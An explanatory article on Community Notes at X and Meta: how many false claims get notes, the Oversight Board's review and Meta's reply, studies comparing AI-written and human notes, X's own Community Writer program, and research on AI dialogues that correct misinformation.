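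NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, identified dozens of posts on X with false claims about the same midterms and found notes on only 13. It reported in October that X had failed to flag 93.1 percent of the false claims. X's owner, Elon Musk, had spread at least four of them, and none of those posts carried a note. Like AFP, NewsGuard chose which claims to check, so neither figure describes all false posts. But these were prominent falsehoods about an approaching vote, the kind a correction system should be most likely to catch.

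### Why accurate notes stay hidden

The agreement rule explains much of the gap. According to research that the Oversight Board cites, 87.7 percent of the notes proposed on X up to January 2025 stayed at the status "Needs More Ratings", and 8.3 percent appeared. Another study in its review found that 74 percent of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never showed that note to readers.

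Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours in several American elections, describes a typical failure in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, because vote totals on the Associated Press website changed while the agency was updating them. The agency, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the story, and fact-checkers quickly published articles about it. People and AI programs both proposed notes, but none passed.

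The rule that makes a published note credible to both sides also blocks notes on the subjects that divide them most. A lower threshold would let through more of the accurate notes on partisan claims, but also more notes that one side regards as propaganda. Professional fact-checkers can publish without the public's agreement, but many readers distrust them as a result.

Given the coverage figures, the lack of a note is also little reason to trust a post more, although the implied truth effect would lead readers to do so.

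### The Oversight Board and Meta's reply

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes beyond the United States. In March 2026 the Board expressed "serious doubts" that notes could deal with harmful misinformation, because they appear late, are few in number and depend on reliable sources. It advised Meta to leave out countries in crisis or conflict, countries with a history of organised disinformation campaigns, and repressive countries until it could show that contributors would be safe.

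The Board also questioned whether the algorithm suits every society. The algorithm places raters on a single scale, which works tolerably where most disputes are between left and right. In a country divided by religion, language and caste, two groups at opposite ends of that scale may both belong to the majority. A note they agree on could then be published even if it harms a minority that neither group listens to.

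Meta had given the Board only limited data, in confidence, and had not asked it to compare notes with fact-checking. The Board therefore did not evaluate how well notes work in the United States, and most of its evidence came from X. Full Fact welcomed the opinion in *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution*, and added that fact-checkers deliberately choose the most harmful claims, which note-writers don't have to do. Full Fact is a fact-checking organisation and so has an interest in the answer, but the Instagram figures support its point.

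Meta agreed in its *Community Notes PAO*, last updated in June 2026, to carry out part of the Board's main recommendation and to report on its criteria for choosing countries. It said that notes are "not a replacement for our content moderation". Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with elections. These removals address the Board's concern about the most dangerous posts, but notes remain the main response to most others in the United States, probably including the one about lead.

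In September Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there, with no date for the change. The Oversight Board, which had made no recommendation in March about whether to keep fact-checking, now asked Meta to keep both fact-checking and notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Fact-checkers' articles are among the sources that notes on X cite most. If Meta stops paying for those articles, contributors will have fewer of them to link to.

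### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Outside developers can connect a program that reads posts where users have requested a note, looks for evidence and proposes a note. X labels the note as AI-written, and human contributors rate it under the same rule as any other.

Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the first field evaluation of AI-written notes. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their program wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts.

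| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Published as helpful | 13.1 percent | 18.0 percent |
| Judged not helpful | 1.1 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average score when the same people rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes on average. Centrists preferred them most, by about 10 percentage points, and right-leaning raters least. The advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

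The AI notes were still published less often, probably mostly because of timing. X showed the program a post only after enough users had requested a note, while people could write one at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI note. Later notes received fewer ratings, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers seven months of data to March 2026, seems to contradict this. It found that 18.0 percent of AI notes were shown, compared with 8.9 percent of human ones. But it compared all notes on all posts, and AI programs write only where users have already asked for a correction, while people also write notes on obscure posts that hardly anyone will rate. Li and Bakker's comparison of notes on the same posts is a fairer test of quality, while R Street's better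 reflects what the system as a whole produces.

### Who runs the AI writers

Even before AI accounts began writing notes, a small group of users wrote many of those that appeared. In 2024 the top 1 percent of authors produced almost a third of the helpful notes, according to Indicator. Columbia Journalism Review reported that there were eight AI accounts early on, and that they wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes visible each day. When a similar number of accounts were writing half of the total, Indicator described power as passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

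By October 2026 DiResta had found that X itself ran the six AI accounts that dominated the system. In September, Miller and colleagues, who work for X, had already described the company's program, the Community Writer. In June 2026 the program wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that appeared. It partly uses a version of Grok, X's AI model, trained on notes that raters had found helpful.

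Miller and colleagues have published the program's code, and they stress that raters still decide what appears and that the program obeys the same limits as outsiders' programs. The program adds a good deal, since 42 percent of the posts with a published note in June had only AI notes, and the daily number of published notes rose 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived. It also uses raters' time well, producing 52 percent of published notes from 22 percent of all ratings.

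The Community Writer is efficient partly because it withdraws notes that it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This may remove accurate notes on divisive subjects before most raters see them. The program learns to write notes that raters across the political spectrum will approve, and what they approve is closer to the truth on vaccines than on a disputed vote count. Although the company does not choose which notes succeed, its software now selects much of what contributors rate.

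Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so DiResta's own program, which proposes notes about elections, often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an official has already published.

### Talking with an AI instead of reading a note

Unlike a note, which gives every reader the same few sentences, a conversation can respond to a particular person's reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model then argued with them over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Hardly any platform correction has had an effect that lasted as well, though these participants had agreed to take part in the conversation.

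The conversations may not teach people to judge claims on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged news items, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items without help. Accuracy was 21 percent higher on average with the AI's help, but by the fourth week accuracy on new items without it had fallen by about 15 percent. The study is small, and tiredness with the task may account for some of the fall. If the result holds up, such a conversation is a correction rather than a boost, and the woman with the post about lead might learn the truth about boiling but be no better at judging the next post about her water.

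### Whether faster notes bring back the old worry

Publishing notes sooner increases the number of readers who see a correction when they open a post. It doesn't change what each of those readers experiences, because a note that is already up when someone opens the post is a real-time correction. Garrett and Weeks found in 2013 that an immediate correction did little for the readers most hostile to the facts, but that limit may apply to existing notes as much as to faster ones.

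The evidence from X about hostile readers is fairly reassuring. Notes had a larger effect when they appeared sooner after a post was published, and they worked on both sides of politics. The weaker effect among people who already knew the author most resembles the resistance of 2013, but reposting in that group still fell by more than half. However, these studies counted reposts and did not measure beliefs. A hostile reader may stop sharing a claim to avoid embarrassment but still believe it.

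The greater risk of speed is that a note may be wrong. DiResta observes that rumours are potent partly because some turn out to be true, and someone who knows what happened has to explain it before any program can repeat the explanation. An AI can draft a note within minutes, but people still have to rate it. In R Street's data, the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that chance could explain.

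X could publish notes sooner by accepting fewer ratings or by relying on predictions of what raters would say, but either change would weaken the check that makes notes trustworthy. Mistaken notes would also do more harm if they appeared earlier. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a note at the second hour roughly halves a post's total reposts, so a mistaken note at that point would reduce reposts of a true warning by about as much.
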